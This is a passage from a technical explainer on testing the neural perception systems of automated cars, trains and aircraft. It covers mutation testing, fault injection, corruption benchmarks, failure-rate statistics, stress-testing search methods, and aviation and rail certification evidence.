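Ma and colleagues discard every test image that the original network gets wrong before they calculate the mutation score. If a network misses all firefighters, this step removes every firefighter image, and the remaining images could still score 100%. Like neuron coverage, the mutation score measures the test set and does not show whether the network is good enough.

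DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, creates mutants that are meant to imitate human mistakes, unlike those of Ma and colleagues. Its developers collected real faults from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the code-sharing site GitHub and interviews with experts, and derived 35 kinds of mutation from them. They implemented 24 of these, all of which require retraining the model.

### Why one training run is not enough

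Training is partly random because the weights start at random values and the training program usually shuffles the images. If a team trains the same detector twice, the two copies will probably disagree about some difficult images. Under the one-wrong-answer rule, a copy with no introduced fault could therefore count as a killed mutant.

DeepCrime trains the original and each mutant several times and compares their accuracies with a statistical test. A mutant counts as killed if the difference is large enough and its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect.

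Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) found in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* that a larger test set can score worse under this rule. They later criticised NeuraL Coverage for the same flaw. In their experiment, 800 handwritten digits killed a mutant with a changed batch size, but 900 digits, including the same 800, did not. The extra digits can add random variation without increasing the difference between the networks.

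They propose testing each image separately with Fisher's exact test, which compares two sets of counts. Suppose a team trains the crossing detector 20 times as designed and 20 times for each of four mutants. For each mutant, the table shows the image with the lowest p-value. The counts in the middle two rows come from an example by Kim and colleagues, and the rest are invented.

| Mutant | Original copies that detect the pedestrian | Mutant copies that detect the pedestrian | p-value | Killed? |
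|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most labels on children deleted | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Training stopped early | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.031 | Yes |
| Learning rate lowered | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.082 | No |
| Images with low sun removed | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 1.00 | No |

For the third mutant, the probability of exactly these counts, given 28 detections in 40 attempts, is

C(20, 17) × C(20, 11) / C(40, 28) = 0.034

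where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the more extreme results on the same side gives 0.041, and including equally unlikely results in the other direction gives 0.082. A team that asked only whether the mutant was worse would use 0.041 and count it as killed.

The mutation score is 2/4, or 50%. The fourth mutant is the most informative. Either the test set has too few images with low sun, or the detector handles low sun without training on it.

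Adding images can't lower the score, because an image that kills a mutant still kills it when the team adds others. But the team now runs a separate test on every image, and some will give a low p-value by luck. With 200 images that every version detects about half the time, up to ten could kill a harmless mutant. Kim and colleagues let users require more than one killing image, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

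A low mutation score can also guide the search for new tests. *DeepMetis* (2021) describes a generator that adds inputs to a weak test set until the set kills certain mutants. In 82% of runs, averaged across two subjects, the enlarged sets also killed mutants that the generator had not used. The evaluation covered only mutants.

### Whether the mutants resemble real faults

The 2025 study by Ahmed and colleagues compared mutants with 86 real faults in image classifiers and other classification programs, for which both the faulty and the corrected version were available. They trained each version five times. For each test input, they calculated the share of copies that got it wrong when the corrected version got it right, and then measured how far a mutant and a real fault overlapped:

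similarity = Σ min(mutant, fault) / Σ max(mutant, fault)

Suppose a mutant has shares of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 on three images and the real fault has 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The similarity is 0.8/2.0, or 0.4.

DeepCrime's retrained mutants had the highest typical similarity for 64 of the 86 faults, with ties counted in their favour. DeepMutation++, which alters networks after training, had the highest for the other 22. But DeepCrime's similarities were low, with medians of about 0.15 to 0.25 for its different kinds of mutation, so most of the failures did not overlap. Both tools did worse on faults in the training data than on faults in the program. This matters for perception, where wrong labels and missing groups of people are among the main concerns.

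Retraining is also slow. In an earlier comparison on LeNet, a small digit-recognition network, DeepMutation++ took less than 49 minutes and DeepCrime took more than 123 hours. The example with four mutants requires 100 training runs. If each run for a large detector took two days on one machine, grading one test set would take 200 machine-days, and the team would have to start again after changing the design.

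In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) tried to get realistic mutants without this drawback. They trained a second network on 25,252 pairs of original and mutated classifiers to predict how a given mutation would change the weights. They then compared four methods on 12 real faults.

| Source of the mutants | Median similarity to the real fault |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
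| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random weight changes, equal in size to TensorMutation's | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Only TensorMutation's lead over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. The random changes came close to DeepCrime, which suggests that the size of a change accounts for much of the resemblance. The evidence is inconclusive because it covers only 12 faults in small classifiers, and two of those faults had test sets so poor that every method scored zero. On the ten faults with enough failures to compare, DeepCrime's mutants typically caused about a quarter as many wrong answers as the real fault. A test set that kills these mutants might therefore catch the real fault more easily, provided it contains the right images.

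### Mutants of detectors and driving systems

A detector returns a list of boxes, so a tester has to decide which differences in that list kill a mutant. In *UAMTERS*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made mutants of detectors from three robots, which find screws, human faces and stickers on laptops. They did this without retraining, by switching off neurons at random while the detector ran. They counted a box as missed if the mutant returned no box of the same class whose IoU with it was above 0.5.

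When one affected image was enough to kill a mutant, all three sets of face images scored a perfect 1.000. Lu and colleagues then calculated the share of the original's boxes that the mutants lost:

object-level score = missed boxes / (missed boxes + matched boxes)

For one face detector, the object-level score was 0.499 for images with few faces, 0.320 for a middle group and 0.192 for crowded images. These scores separate the test sets, but they may mainly reflect how fragile the detections in each set are. They do not show that the images with few faces would reveal more real faults. For the screw detector, the simpler image-level score separated the sets well. Photographs with varied exposure revealed missed screws in all of the mutants and photographs under normal light in none, but the varied-exposure set was five times as large.

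In *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shin (2026) proposes mutating the messages between parts of a driving system instead of mutating the neural network. A mutant might delete a pedestrian from the list of road users for half a second, or add a ghost object. This requires no retraining, but every test needs a closed-loop simulation.

In the junction example, half a second of missed detections did no harm when the child appeared 20 m ahead but caused a collision when she appeared 9 m ahead. By Shin's definitions, a mutant that removes her from the detections for that long is weakly killed at 20 m, because the car's commands change but its safety does not, and strongly killed at 9 m. A set of scenarios without such a close call would be inadequate. Shin presents no experiments and says that researchers still have to establish whether the coupling effect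 holds for driving systems. When a simulator gives different results on repeated runs, whether a mutant is killed also has to be judged statistically.

### Flipped bits

Engineers use fault injection because hardware sometimes fails. A particle of cosmic radiation can flip a bit in a chip's memory, and a damaged memory cell can be stuck at 0 or 1. A flipped bit in a weight affects the processing of every image until the computer reloads the weights, while a flipped bit in an activation (a neuron's output for the current image) affects only that image.

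The effect of flipping a bit in a network weight depends on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of the weight 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm the other values in the network. Weights compressed to 8-bit whole numbers are less vulnerable, because one flip can change a weight by at most half the format's range.

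Qutub, Geissler and colleagues injected hardware faults into several object detectors in *Hardware Faults That Matter* (2022), with automated driving as a main application. In the worst cases, a single flipped bit produced more than 100 false detections in an image or removed about 90% of the correct ones. A bit stuck at 1 could create ghost objects that persisted throughout an image sequence, so a tracking function might accept them as real. Typical effects are smaller. In the 32-bit floating-point format, flipping any one of 23 bits changes a value by at most half.

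One defence is to record the highest activation in each layer on ordinary images and cut off anything above it. Engineers can measure how much this helps by running the same fault injections with and without the limit.

### Faulty sensors

To imitate a sensor fault, testers alter recorded or simulated data before the network receives them. They can blur part of the image to imitate dirt on the lens, set pixels to black to imitate dead ones, or delete lidar points to imitate lost returns. To imitate bad calibration, they change the sensor's mounting angle or position in the software's settings. If a camera points 1° to the side of its assumed direction, a pedestrian 50 m away appears 87 cm from her true position. This error violates the 50 cm requirement at the crossing even if the network's bounding box in the image is perfect.

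*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) measured how camera failures affect detectors that combine images from six cameras around a car. For one of them, DETR3D, the nuScenes detection score fell from 0.42 to 0.29 when whole cameras dropped out and to 0.26 when individual images went missing. Some loss is unavoidable, because no network can detect a cyclist who would have appeared only in the failed camera's images. The car can still tolerate the fault if it detects that the camera has failed and slows down or stops. A detection score doesn't measure that response, so a complete test also has to check it.

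### Corrupted images

Corruption benchmarks apply a fixed list of disturbances to a labelled data set, so that researchers can compare networks under the same conditions. Later benchmarks followed the one Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, which has 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. Because the original labels still apply, researchers can count errors directly, whereas metamorphic tests that use weather transformations compare a network's outputs with each other.

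Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues applied the same 15 corruptions to Cityscapes in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019). The average precision of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell from 36.4% on clean images to a mean of 12.2% across all corruptions and strengths. Adding training images repainted in the style of various artworks raised that mean to 17.2%, with almost no loss on clean images. The detector is old, and the mean gives compression errors as much weight as snow, so the result is more useful for comparing training methods than for predicting performance on a winter road.

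The artificial weather is also much simpler than the real thing. In real fog, the contrast of an object falls with its distance d:

remaining contrast = e^(−βd)

where β describes the density of the fog. With a visibility of about 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre, so a pedestrian keeps 74% of her contrast at 10 m but only 22% at 50 m. The benchmark's fog is a pattern laid over a flat picture without regard to distance, so it can hide the near pedestrian too much and the far one too little. Real rain also wets the road, puts people under umbrellas and disturbs the camera and lidar at the same time, while a benchmark usually applies one corruption at a time. Wear is harder still to imitate, because scratches and haze build up on a lens over years and stay in the same place from one image to the next.

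## Estimating failure rates and searching for rare failures

Tests with corrupted images and flipped bits show how a network can fail, but not how often it will fail in traffic. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants estimate such rates by reliability demonstration. They draw tests at random from the system's expected use, count the failures and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If failures are rare, random tests reveal few faults to repair, so engineers also use algorithms that search for failures. They can estimate a failure rate from such a search only if they correct for how the algorithm chose the tests.

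### A bound from tests without failures

A nuclear reactor's protection system has to shut the reactor down if, for example, the coolant gets too hot. Such demands are very rare, so engineers simulate them, with each kind in the proportion they expect. These proportions form an operational profile, which *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines as a probability distribution over a system's inputs. Adding the frequency of each condition to a car's ODD turns it into an operational profile.

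Suppose the system fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent. The probability of n demands without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound, used earlier for real runs that had passed in simulation, is the value of p at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One failure in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

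It takes about 30,000 demands without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A common target for failures that would bring down an airliner is one per billion flight hours, and showing that a system meets it would take three billion hours without a failure. Zhao and colleagues describe such ultra-high reliability as unachievable through testing alone.

### Why 10,000 images give no rate per hour

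If a detector finds every pedestrian in 10,000 independent images, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.03% per image. A camera that delivers 30 images a second records 108,000 in an hour, so the bound would correspond to about 32 images with a miss per hour if successive images were independent.

At that speed, 10,000 successive images cover less than six minutes. Suppose they show 40 approaches to a pedestrian, with 250 images each. Images from one approach show the same pedestrian in the same light. If every approach succeeds or fails as a whole, the test has only 40 independent results, and the bound is 7.2% per approach.

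The effective number of independent images probably lies between the number of approaches and the number of images. A rule of thumb for estimating it is to divide the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per approach and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 images are equivalent to about 80 independent ones. But a tester who has recorded no misses can't measure how strongly misses cluster, so it is safer to count approaches.

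Misses also differ in their consequences, since the same run of missed images can be harmless or cause a collision, as in the junction example. A rate per hour therefore needs more than a detection score:

harmful failures per hour = approaches per hour × P(failure per approach) × P(harm per failure)

At 20 approaches an hour, the bound of 7.2% allows up to 1.4 failed approaches an hour. The tester needs closed-loop tests to find out how many of these would cause harm. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* starts instead from an acceptable risk and breaks it down into performance targets for each learned component of the perception function.

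### Hundreds of millions of miles

Counting crashes over whole drives avoids the conversion from images to harm. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. For a probability R of completing one mile without a death, the confidence C after n miles without one is

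C = 1 − R^n

At 95% confidence, the required test distance is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 1,000 cars would take 15 months, but a company running that many cars has probably already put them into service.

This is the most favourable case because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, over which it would cause about 96 deaths. Driving that far would take 100 cars 400 years.

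Testing the rate of a more frequent event takes less driving. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that an automated car causes injuries no more often. A low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate, however, because an automated car might have fewer minor collisions than a human driver but still fail to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

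Mileage also provides little information about perception in particular. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the error does not appear in the crash record.

### Using evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, one of the researchers who proposed a Bayesian alternative objects that nobody would develop a car without extensive precautions. The researcher considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that developers already had.

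A Bayesian analysis expresses that earlier confidence as a prior distribution f(θ), where θ is the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario. After k failures in t independent scenarios, the updated distribution is proportional to

θ^k (1 − θ)^(t − k) f(θ)

The result of Bayesian inference depends on the prior, and developers can rarely justify a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior and uses the least favourable prior that fits it.

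Suppose a team is 90% sure, from its design reviews and earlier tests, that the car fails in at most one approach in 10,000. It wants to be 95% sure of at most one in 1,000. In the least favourable case, the failure rate is exactly one in 10,000 if the team is right and barely above one in 1,000 if it is wrong, because clean tests then distinguish the two cases least well. After n clean approaches, the team's confidence is at least

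0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% after 830 approaches, whereas the classical bound requires 2,995. But a team that starts out only 50% sure needs 3,270, so weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the number of approaches needed here.

Most of the 95% therefore comes from the 90% the team started with, and an assessor should ask how the team got that number. If it came from simulation, it includes any error in the simulator. The team also can't use the same drives as both prior evidence and test results. Like the classical bound, the calculation assumes independent scenarios and a constant failure probability.

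### Choosing tests without distorting the estimate

Random samples contain mostly easy cases, so labelling them is an inefficient way to find misses. A tester can instead label more of the images on which the network seems uncertain, then correct the estimated failure rate for having oversampled them.

Suppose a team has recorded 100,000 approaches in ordinary traffic. The detector's confidence fluctuates in 5,000 of them and is steady in the other 95,000. The team labels a random sample of 500 from each group and finds 50 failures in the first group and one in the second. The raw failure rate of 5.1% is far too high, because half the sample came from a group that makes up only 5% of the traffic. Each sampled approach represents 10 recorded ones in the first group and 190 in the second, so the estimated total is 50 × 10 + 1 × 190 = 690 failures, or 0.69%.

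Zhao and colleagues express this as a sum over groups of scenarios:

θ = Σ θ_i Op_i

Here θ_i is the failure rate in group i, and Op_i is that group's share of actual driving. The estimate stays unbiased only if every approach had some chance of selection. If the team labelled only approaches where the network was uncertain, it would never find a firefighter whom the network missed with high confidence.

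Importance sampling extends this correction to individual scenarios. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution q that favours dangerous ones, then weights each failure by how much more or less common the scenario is in real traffic:

estimate = (1/n) Σ fail(x_i) × Op(x_i) / q(x_i)

The function fail(x_i) is 1 if the car fails in scenario x_i and 0 if it doesn't. In an invented example, a team runs 1,000 simulations in which a child steps into the road.

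| Distance at which the child appears | Share in traffic | Share in the test | Weight | Collisions / runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 m | 0.1% | 40% | 0.0025 | 200 / 400 |
| 10 to 20 m | 0.9% | 40% | 0.0225 | 20 / 400 |
| More than 20 m | 99% | 20% | 4.95 | 0 / 200 |

The estimate is (200 × 0.0025 + 20 × 0.0225) / 1,000, or 0.095%. The team would have expected about one collision in 1,000 runs drawn from ordinary traffic, too few to learn much from.

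The large weight in the last row is a risk, however. A single collision at more than 20 m would raise the estimate more than sixfold, to 0.59%. A poorly chosen q can therefore give a less precise estimate than random sampling. The team also has to know the shares in traffic, and an error in them causes an error in the estimate.

### The most likely path to failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for a failure instead of estimating a rate. Lee and colleagues presented it in 2015 for airborne collision avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation and searches for the most probable way to make the system fail.

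At each step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance a and receives a reward:

- 0 if the system has failed
- log p(a) if the simulation continues, where p(a) is the probability of the disturbance
- −α, a large penalty, if the simulation ends without a failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence that ends in a failure has the highest total reward. For a sequence of three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, the product is 0.001. For a sequence of one disturbance with a probability of 0.01 and two with 0.9 each, it is 0.0081, so this second sequence would receive the higher reward.

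*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a lidar perception system with a neural network that detects objects, a tracking function that follows them and a second network that predicts where they will go. In a first experiment, the algorithm could delete points from one car that was turning left. By deleting 15 points at a single moment, it changed the car's detected heading by almost 180°, so the system predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. An older attack, which at every step deletes the points that matter most to the detector, removed 112 points, and the system no longer detected the car.

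The main experiment used 123 scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long and recorded in clear weather. A physical model of rain removed lidar points, shifted them or added reflections from drops. The system failed if it lost track of a vehicle or placed it more than 2 m from its true position. It also failed if its five most confident predictions of the vehicle's path all ended more than 15 m from the true position. Delecki and colleagues ignored failures that also occurred without rain. For comparison, a random search used the same rain model and the same number of attempts, up to 2,000 per scene.

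| Search method | Rain | Scenes in which it found a failure | Average observations of the vehicle before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 5–15 mm/h | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 5–15 mm/h | 31.7% | 8.6 |
| Random search | 20–40 mm/h | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 20–40 mm/h | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Deletion of critical points | None | 69.1% | 5.8 |

The deletion attack succeeded most often, but it removes exactly the points that a detector needs, which no weather does. Every failure in the table was a tracking failure. When Delecki and colleagues counted only wrong predictions, adaptive stress testing found them in 29.3% of scenes and random search in 21.9%, while the deletion attack found none. In one of these scenes, a car in the next lane pulled away straight ahead, but in the simulated rain the system predicted that it would cut across, which could make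 an automated car brake hard unnecessarily. Adaptive stress testing took 90 minutes per scene on a desktop computer, and random search took 60.

The paper calls these percentages failure rates, but 51.2% is the share of scenes in which up to 2,000 attempts produced at least one failure, so it doesn't mean that perception fails in half of all drives in heavy rain. The probability of the most likely path isn't a failure rate either, since thousands of less likely paths may together be more probable. That probability also depends on the rain model, which treats the disturbance at each step as independent of the one before.

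### Searching driving scenarios

In a closed-loop search, every attempt requires a simulated drive, which took about half a minute in Bernhard's tests. Ul Haq (2022), in *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems*, reduces the number of simulations with surrogate models, which are quick approximations of the simulator. His tool SAMOTA fits them to results from drives it has already simulated, such as how close the car came to a pedestrian in different weather and at different speeds. The search can then try many candidate scenarios on the surrogates and simulate only the promising ones.

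SAMOTA treats each safety requirement as a separate objective, because a scenario that pushes the car out of its lane may not bring it near a pedestrian. If a requirement seems impossible to violate, the search can focus on the others. Ul Haq tested the tool in the CARLA simulator and found that it did better than the alternatives by a statistically significant margin. The surrogate model's predictions can still be wrong in a region that the search has barely simulated, so finding no violations there doesn't show that the region is safe.

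Li and colleagues calculate the positions and speeds at which a safe manoeuvre is only just possible, rather than searching blindly. Their tests bypass perception.

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) presents SimsV, a tool that tests a driving system with its perception included. Pham, Yang and Yang used it to test version 7.0 of Baidu's Apollo, with simulated cameras and lidar but no radar. SimsV changes a scene by adding, removing, moving, swapping or turning an obstacle, or by changing its speed. It keeps the new scene if Apollo overlooks more obstacles than before or, in another version, if the scene activates neurons that earlier scenes had not. The second version adapts coverage-guided fuzzing to whole driving scenes.

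Pham and colleagues ran 1,200 five-second rounds. In the 300 rounds that combined camera and lidar and used neuron coverage as the guide, the median recall was 0.6, so Apollo missed at least four in ten obstacles in half of those rounds. (The paper gives six in ten, which seems to be a mistake.) Apollo detected a typical car in 80% of frames but a typical pedestrian in only 30%.

The researchers then let selected rounds continue for up to 45 seconds to see whether the perception errors mattered. Eleven rounds ended badly, eight of them in a collision. In one, the car turned left and hit a deer that Apollo never detected. In another, Apollo began to detect a pedestrian reliably only half a second before impact, and in the four seconds before that it detected the pedestrian in 45% of frames. Nobody repeated the drives on a road, so some of these errors may come from the simulated sensor data.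 The eight collisions in 1,200 rounds can't be used to estimate a collision rate, because SimsV selected the scenes for their perception errors and the researchers chose which rounds to continue.

### Finding faults and reducing risk

If a team repairs every fault that a search finds, does the car become safer than it would after the same number of random tests? Zhao and colleagues show that the answer depends on where the faults are. Suppose a car has one fault that causes failures in a share q of real scenarios, and the team repairs it as soon as a test reveals it. After t random tests from ordinary traffic, the expected failure rate is

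q (1 − q)^t

In a directed search, let d be the chance that each test reveals the fault. The expected rate is then

q (1 − d)^t

The search is better only if d is larger than q. For example, a team may divide the ODD into 100 kinds of scenario and run ten tests of each. Suppose the fault occurs in only one kind. If that kind makes up 0.1% of traffic, 1,000 random tests would include about one such scenario, so the ten directed tests have a better chance of finding the fault. If it makes up 20% of traffic, random testing would include about 200 such scenarios and have the better chance.

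A search may also find many faults whose repair would barely change the risk for a single car. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, who found that more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. In a fleet of 100,000 cars in constant use, however, one such fault would cause about 20 failures a year, so it is worth repairing if a failure could kill someone.

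### One estimate from real and simulated drives

Real drives are scarce and simulated ones may be biased, so several recent methods combine them. One is Sim2Val, the control-variate method introduced earlier. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show how much this can help. With n paired drives, k extra simulations and a correlation ρ between real and simulated results, the best possible variance is

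variance = (1/n) × (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

where F is the result of a real drive. Without any correlation, the simulations add nothing.

Luo and colleagues used a neural reconstruction tool to simulate 138 real drives through intersections, and added 781 further simulations. The real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Combining the real and simulated data reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. The same precision would have required 807 real drives without simulation.

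That correlation is unusually favourable, because the simulator rebuilt the recorded drives and the same driving policy controlled the car in the real and simulated versions. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulations hardly helped. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62. Luo and colleagues say that matching this improvement would have required 38% more real tests, but the variances they report imply only about 6% more. This is probably because the 38% figure doesn't count the real tests used to train the correction.

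Sim2Val estimates averages, and the paper acknowledges that the method doesn't address rare, severe outcomes. If none of the 138 real drives includes a collision, the team can't measure a correlation between real and simulated collisions, and the formula gives the simulations no weight. The upper bound on the collision rate remains about 2.1% per drive, however many simulations the team adds. The theory also assumes that all drives are a random sample of the intended use, but companies tend to collect interesting ones.

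*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a related method, prediction-powered inference, to calculate confidence intervals for robot performance from a few paired trials and many simulations. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) applies control variates to the search for failures. For each candidate scenario, its method combines predictions for the real system with results from an easier-to-run substitute in similar scenarios, then uses the combined estimate to choose the next test.

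### New software and new traffic

All these estimates apply only to one version of the software in one pattern of traffic. Retraining changes weights that the network uses for every image, so a network retrained to detect firefighters may become worse at detecting children. Traffic also changes as new roads, roadworks and kinds of vehicle appear.

When only the mix of traffic changes, the team can often reuse its results by updating each group's share in the sum. Suppose the car fails in 0.1% of approaches by day and 1% at night. If the share of night driving rises from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises from 0.19% to 0.37%. But if electric scooters appear in a city that had none, the team has no results for them to reweight, so the car's failure rate around scooters is unknown.

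Software updates make failure rates harder to estimate. A team can quickly run the new version on old recordings, but this shows only open-loop errors. If the team keeps choosing versions that do well on the same recordings, those recordings are no longer an independent test. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the trend in failures as engineers repair faults, but Zhao and colleagues warn that these models occasionally make seriously wrong predictions, even for systems on which they are usually accurate.

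A team can also treat the old version's record as prior evidence for the new one. Suppose a Bayesian analysis made the team 95% sure that the old version met its target, and the team is 90% sure that the update made nothing worse. It can then be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the target, because the two doubts add up to at most 15%. Any further confidence has to come from new tests. The 90% needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of both versions on fresh recordings. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* reports that later work has extended the Bayesian method to changes in the car or its use, but adds that strong claims remain hard to prove.

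## What aviation, rail and road rules accept as evidence

A team that has estimated its detector's failure rate still has to convince an authority or an independent assessor that the system is safe enough. Each field's rules determine what counts as evidence, and most of the rules in aviation, rail and road transport were designed for software that people write line by line.

### Aviation: from requirements to data

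No test campaign can show that flight software fails less than once in a billion flight hours, so regulators rely heavily on evidence of how engineers developed and checked it. Under the DO-178C standard, engineers break each requirement down until it is detailed enough to program. They then record which lines of code implement it and which tests check it.

Suppose a warning must sound if an aircraft descends below 150 m with its wheels up. An assessor can trace this requirement to a few lines of code and to tests at 149 m and 151 m. The assessor can also trace code back to requirements. If none of the requirements' tests execute a line, a requirement or a test is missing, or the line does something nobody intended. Measuring structural coverage, including MC/DC for the most critical software, helps engineers find such lines.

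In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) use an analysis by Dmitriev and colleagues to show that traceability and code coverage don't work for a learned model. Its weights don't correspond to particular requirements, and almost any input runs all its code. Reviewers also can't check the model by reading it, but tests on data sets can still meet some of the standard's verification objectives.

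The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its alternative learning assurance. It extends the checks to the data and the training. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report with the Swiss company Daedalean, turns the V into a W:

1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component.
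2. They collect and prepare the data, and plan the training.
3. They train the model and verify the result.
4. They implement the trained model in the form that will run on the aircraft, and verify it again.
5. They check the data and the learning independently, then check the component against its requirements.

The second verification can reveal errors that appear only after engineers compress the model for the aircraft's hardware.

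EASA (2026) suggests that authorities could ask applicants how they selected and labelled the data, whether the data are representative, and whether the tests include abnormal conditions and edge cases. They could also ask how anyone will notice if performance declines after approval. The amount of evidence should rise with the risk and with how far people rely on the output. There is no general pass mark, such as a maximum share of missed objects.

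In aviation, as with driving conditions, it is hard to establish whether data are representative. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, from a two-year research project, proposes a grid for choosing methods to assess whether a data set is complete and representative.

Most of this is still guidance or draft regulation. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 for ten weeks of comment. It adds advanced automation, the closest counterpart to a driverless car, where a person may have little or no chance to intervene. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

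Such guidance could apply to perception tasks such as runway detection. Runway detection is easier to specify than pedestrian detection, because a runway has a surveyed position and standard markings, and aircraft approach it along much the same path. A tester can use the aircraft's recorded position to calculate where the runway should appear in each image. Researchers can also render approaches from satellite pictures. LARD, an open data set from 2023, includes both rendered approaches and images from videos of real landings.

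Speed and distance make runway detection harder. A runway 45 m wide and 3 km away spans about 17 pixels in an image 1,280 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, and an aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers that distance in 43 seconds. The aircraft can't stop in the air, but the pilot can usually climb and try again if the system finds no runway. A runway reported in the wrong place may therefore be more dangerous than a missed one, whereas at a pedestrian crossing the main danger is missing a person. The approach also has little traffic, although detecting a vehicle on the runway is a separate task.

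### Rail: a fixed route and a long braking distance

A driverless train has to detect obstacles in the space it needs around the track, and people who are in that space or close enough for the suction of a passing train to endanger them. It must also avoid unjustified emergency braking, so false detections matter as well as missed ones, as they do for a car.

European rail rules allow three ways to decide how much risk is acceptable: following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. According to Thomas and Conrad, no universal code exists for safety-critical machine learning. Driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run in a protected environment.

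Human drivers are also difficult to use as a benchmark. The simple assumption that a driver makes one error in 1,000 hours sets a demanding target for the machine. But Thomas and Conrad cite recent work by Lahneche and colleagues, who found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

The German research project safe.trAIn estimated the risk explicitly and considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. If each encounter with an obstacle counts as one demand, 299 independent encounters without a failure would support that target at 95% confidence. Testing that many encounters is feasible, unlike testing for a billion flight hours, but they still have to represent the obstacles, weather and light on the railway line.

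Trains need much more distance to stop than cars, and they can't steer around an obstacle. At 100 km/h, a train that brakes at 0.9 m/s² needs about 430 m. With the camera from the runway example, a person half a metre wide would span just over one pixel at that distance, compared with 11 pixels at 50 m. A train therefore needs a camera with a narrower field of view or other long-range sensors, and testers can't simply reuse recordings from car cameras.

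Perception is easier to test on a train than on a car, because a train follows a track that engineers can record in advance, while a car may turn into any street in its ODD. In *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, Wild, Becker and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a test method that uses this advantage.

In one concept, an ordinary train with a driver first records the line with cameras, lidar and other sensors. Software turns the recording into a three-dimensional model of the track, trees and buildings. Engineers divide the line into operational situations, such as open track, stations and level crossings, and generate scenarios for each. At a level crossing, the simulator might add a car that blocks the track. The tests lead to a verdict for the whole line and show its weak spots.

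Wild and colleagues cite experiments by Talwar and colleagues in which object detection became much worse when the training and test data differed in local features such as lane width. These differences mattered more than visual realism, which is a good reason to model the actual railway line. However, a recording made in summer won't show the line under snow, and level crossings still bring unpredictable road traffic onto the track.

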